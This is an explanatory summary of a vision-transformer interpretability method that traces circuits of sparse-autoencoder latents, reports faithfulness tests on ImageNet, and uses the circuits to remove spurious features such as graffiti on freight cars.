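A neuron path shows which units are influential but not what they respond to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* combines interventions with the latents of sparse autoencoders, which are easier to name than units. The method represents the tokens after each block as latents plus an error term for what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It averages each latent over all tokens, so it traces which latents matter but not where in the image they are active.

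The method then estimates how much a latent u in one layer affects the class score m through a latent d in the next layer. If ũ is the median value of u over the dataset, the estimate is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-\tilde u)$$

Suppose u is 3 and its median is 1. If raising u by 1 raises d by 0.5, and raising d by 1 raises the score by 2, then I = (3 − 1) × 0.5 × 2 = 2. Resetting u to its median should lower the score by about 2 through this connection. The estimate assumes that the effects stay proportional over the whole change, so it doesn't require running the network again for every latent.

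The method starts at the last layer and selects the k latents with the largest effect on the score. It then works back to the first layer, selecting in each layer the k latents with the largest effect through those already chosen. The selected latents form a circuit. Because gradients in transformers are noisy, the method corrects them before using them to estimate these effects.

Real interventions then test the circuit C. One test asks how much of the score remains when only the circuit keeps its actual values. If G is the full set of latents and ∅ the empty circuit, the faithfulness is

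$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

If the full score were 10, the empty circuit scored 2 and the selected circuit scored 9, the faithfulness would be 7/8, or 87.5%. A second test resets the circuit to its median values and measures how much of the score is lost. A third resets the circuit's latents in one layer and measures how far its latents in later layers fall. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

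| Test | What the circuit contains | Label-trained ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score kept by the circuit alone | Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| | Selected original units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| | Selected latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Score lost without the circuit | Random latents | 78.1% | 90.1% | 84.4% |
| | Selected latents | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Fall in the circuit's later latents | Random latents | 35.6% | 33.9% | 31.1% |
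| | Selected latents | 54.5% | 54.8% | 53.8% |

The second test is the least informative, although its result looks the most impressive. Removing random latents already destroys 78% to 90% of the score, so a loss of nearly 100% is only weak evidence that the method picked the right ones. The first test distinguishes selected latents from random ones much better: in the label-trained ViT, the selected latents alone kept 94% of the score, while random ones kept 30%. The same selection method did much worse with original units, especially in CLIP, which suggests that latents better describe what these networks compute with.

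The averages include circuits much larger than a person can read. A circuit with three latents per layer gives a simple account of how the ViT classifies a photograph of a Granny Smith apple. Latents for green dominate layers 0 to 5, a latent for round shapes appears in layer 6, and one for round fruit appears in layer 8. From layer 9, a latent specific to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape. This is better evidence that the ViT uses colour than a green reconstruction would be, since the green latents are in the circuit because of their estimated effect on the class score. A direct test of this account would be to reset only the green latents for many such photographs.

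The same method has been more useful where a network relies on something it shouldn't. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, and the circuit for one photograph of a freight car contained latents for graffiti, containers and wheels. For each of seven classes with known problems of this kind, the researchers examined one photograph, found the misleading latent and removed it from the network.

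They then measured how well the network separates images of the real object from images that contain only the misleading feature, such as graffiti on a wall. The measure, called AUC, is the probability that a random image of the first kind gets a higher class score than a random image of the second kind. It rose from 0.854 to 0.904 on average, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs fell by about a third. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, an older method that analyses all the training images of each class, reached an AUC of 0.917.

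Removing the latent made the network better at telling freight cars from images without them, so the latent had been contributing to mistakes, whether or not "graffiti" is the right name for it. The right name still matters for predicting which other photographs the network is likely to get wrong, and pictures or example photographs can help to find that name. The seven classes in the test were already known to have misleading features, so the test doesn't show how often the method would find a problem that nobody suspected.
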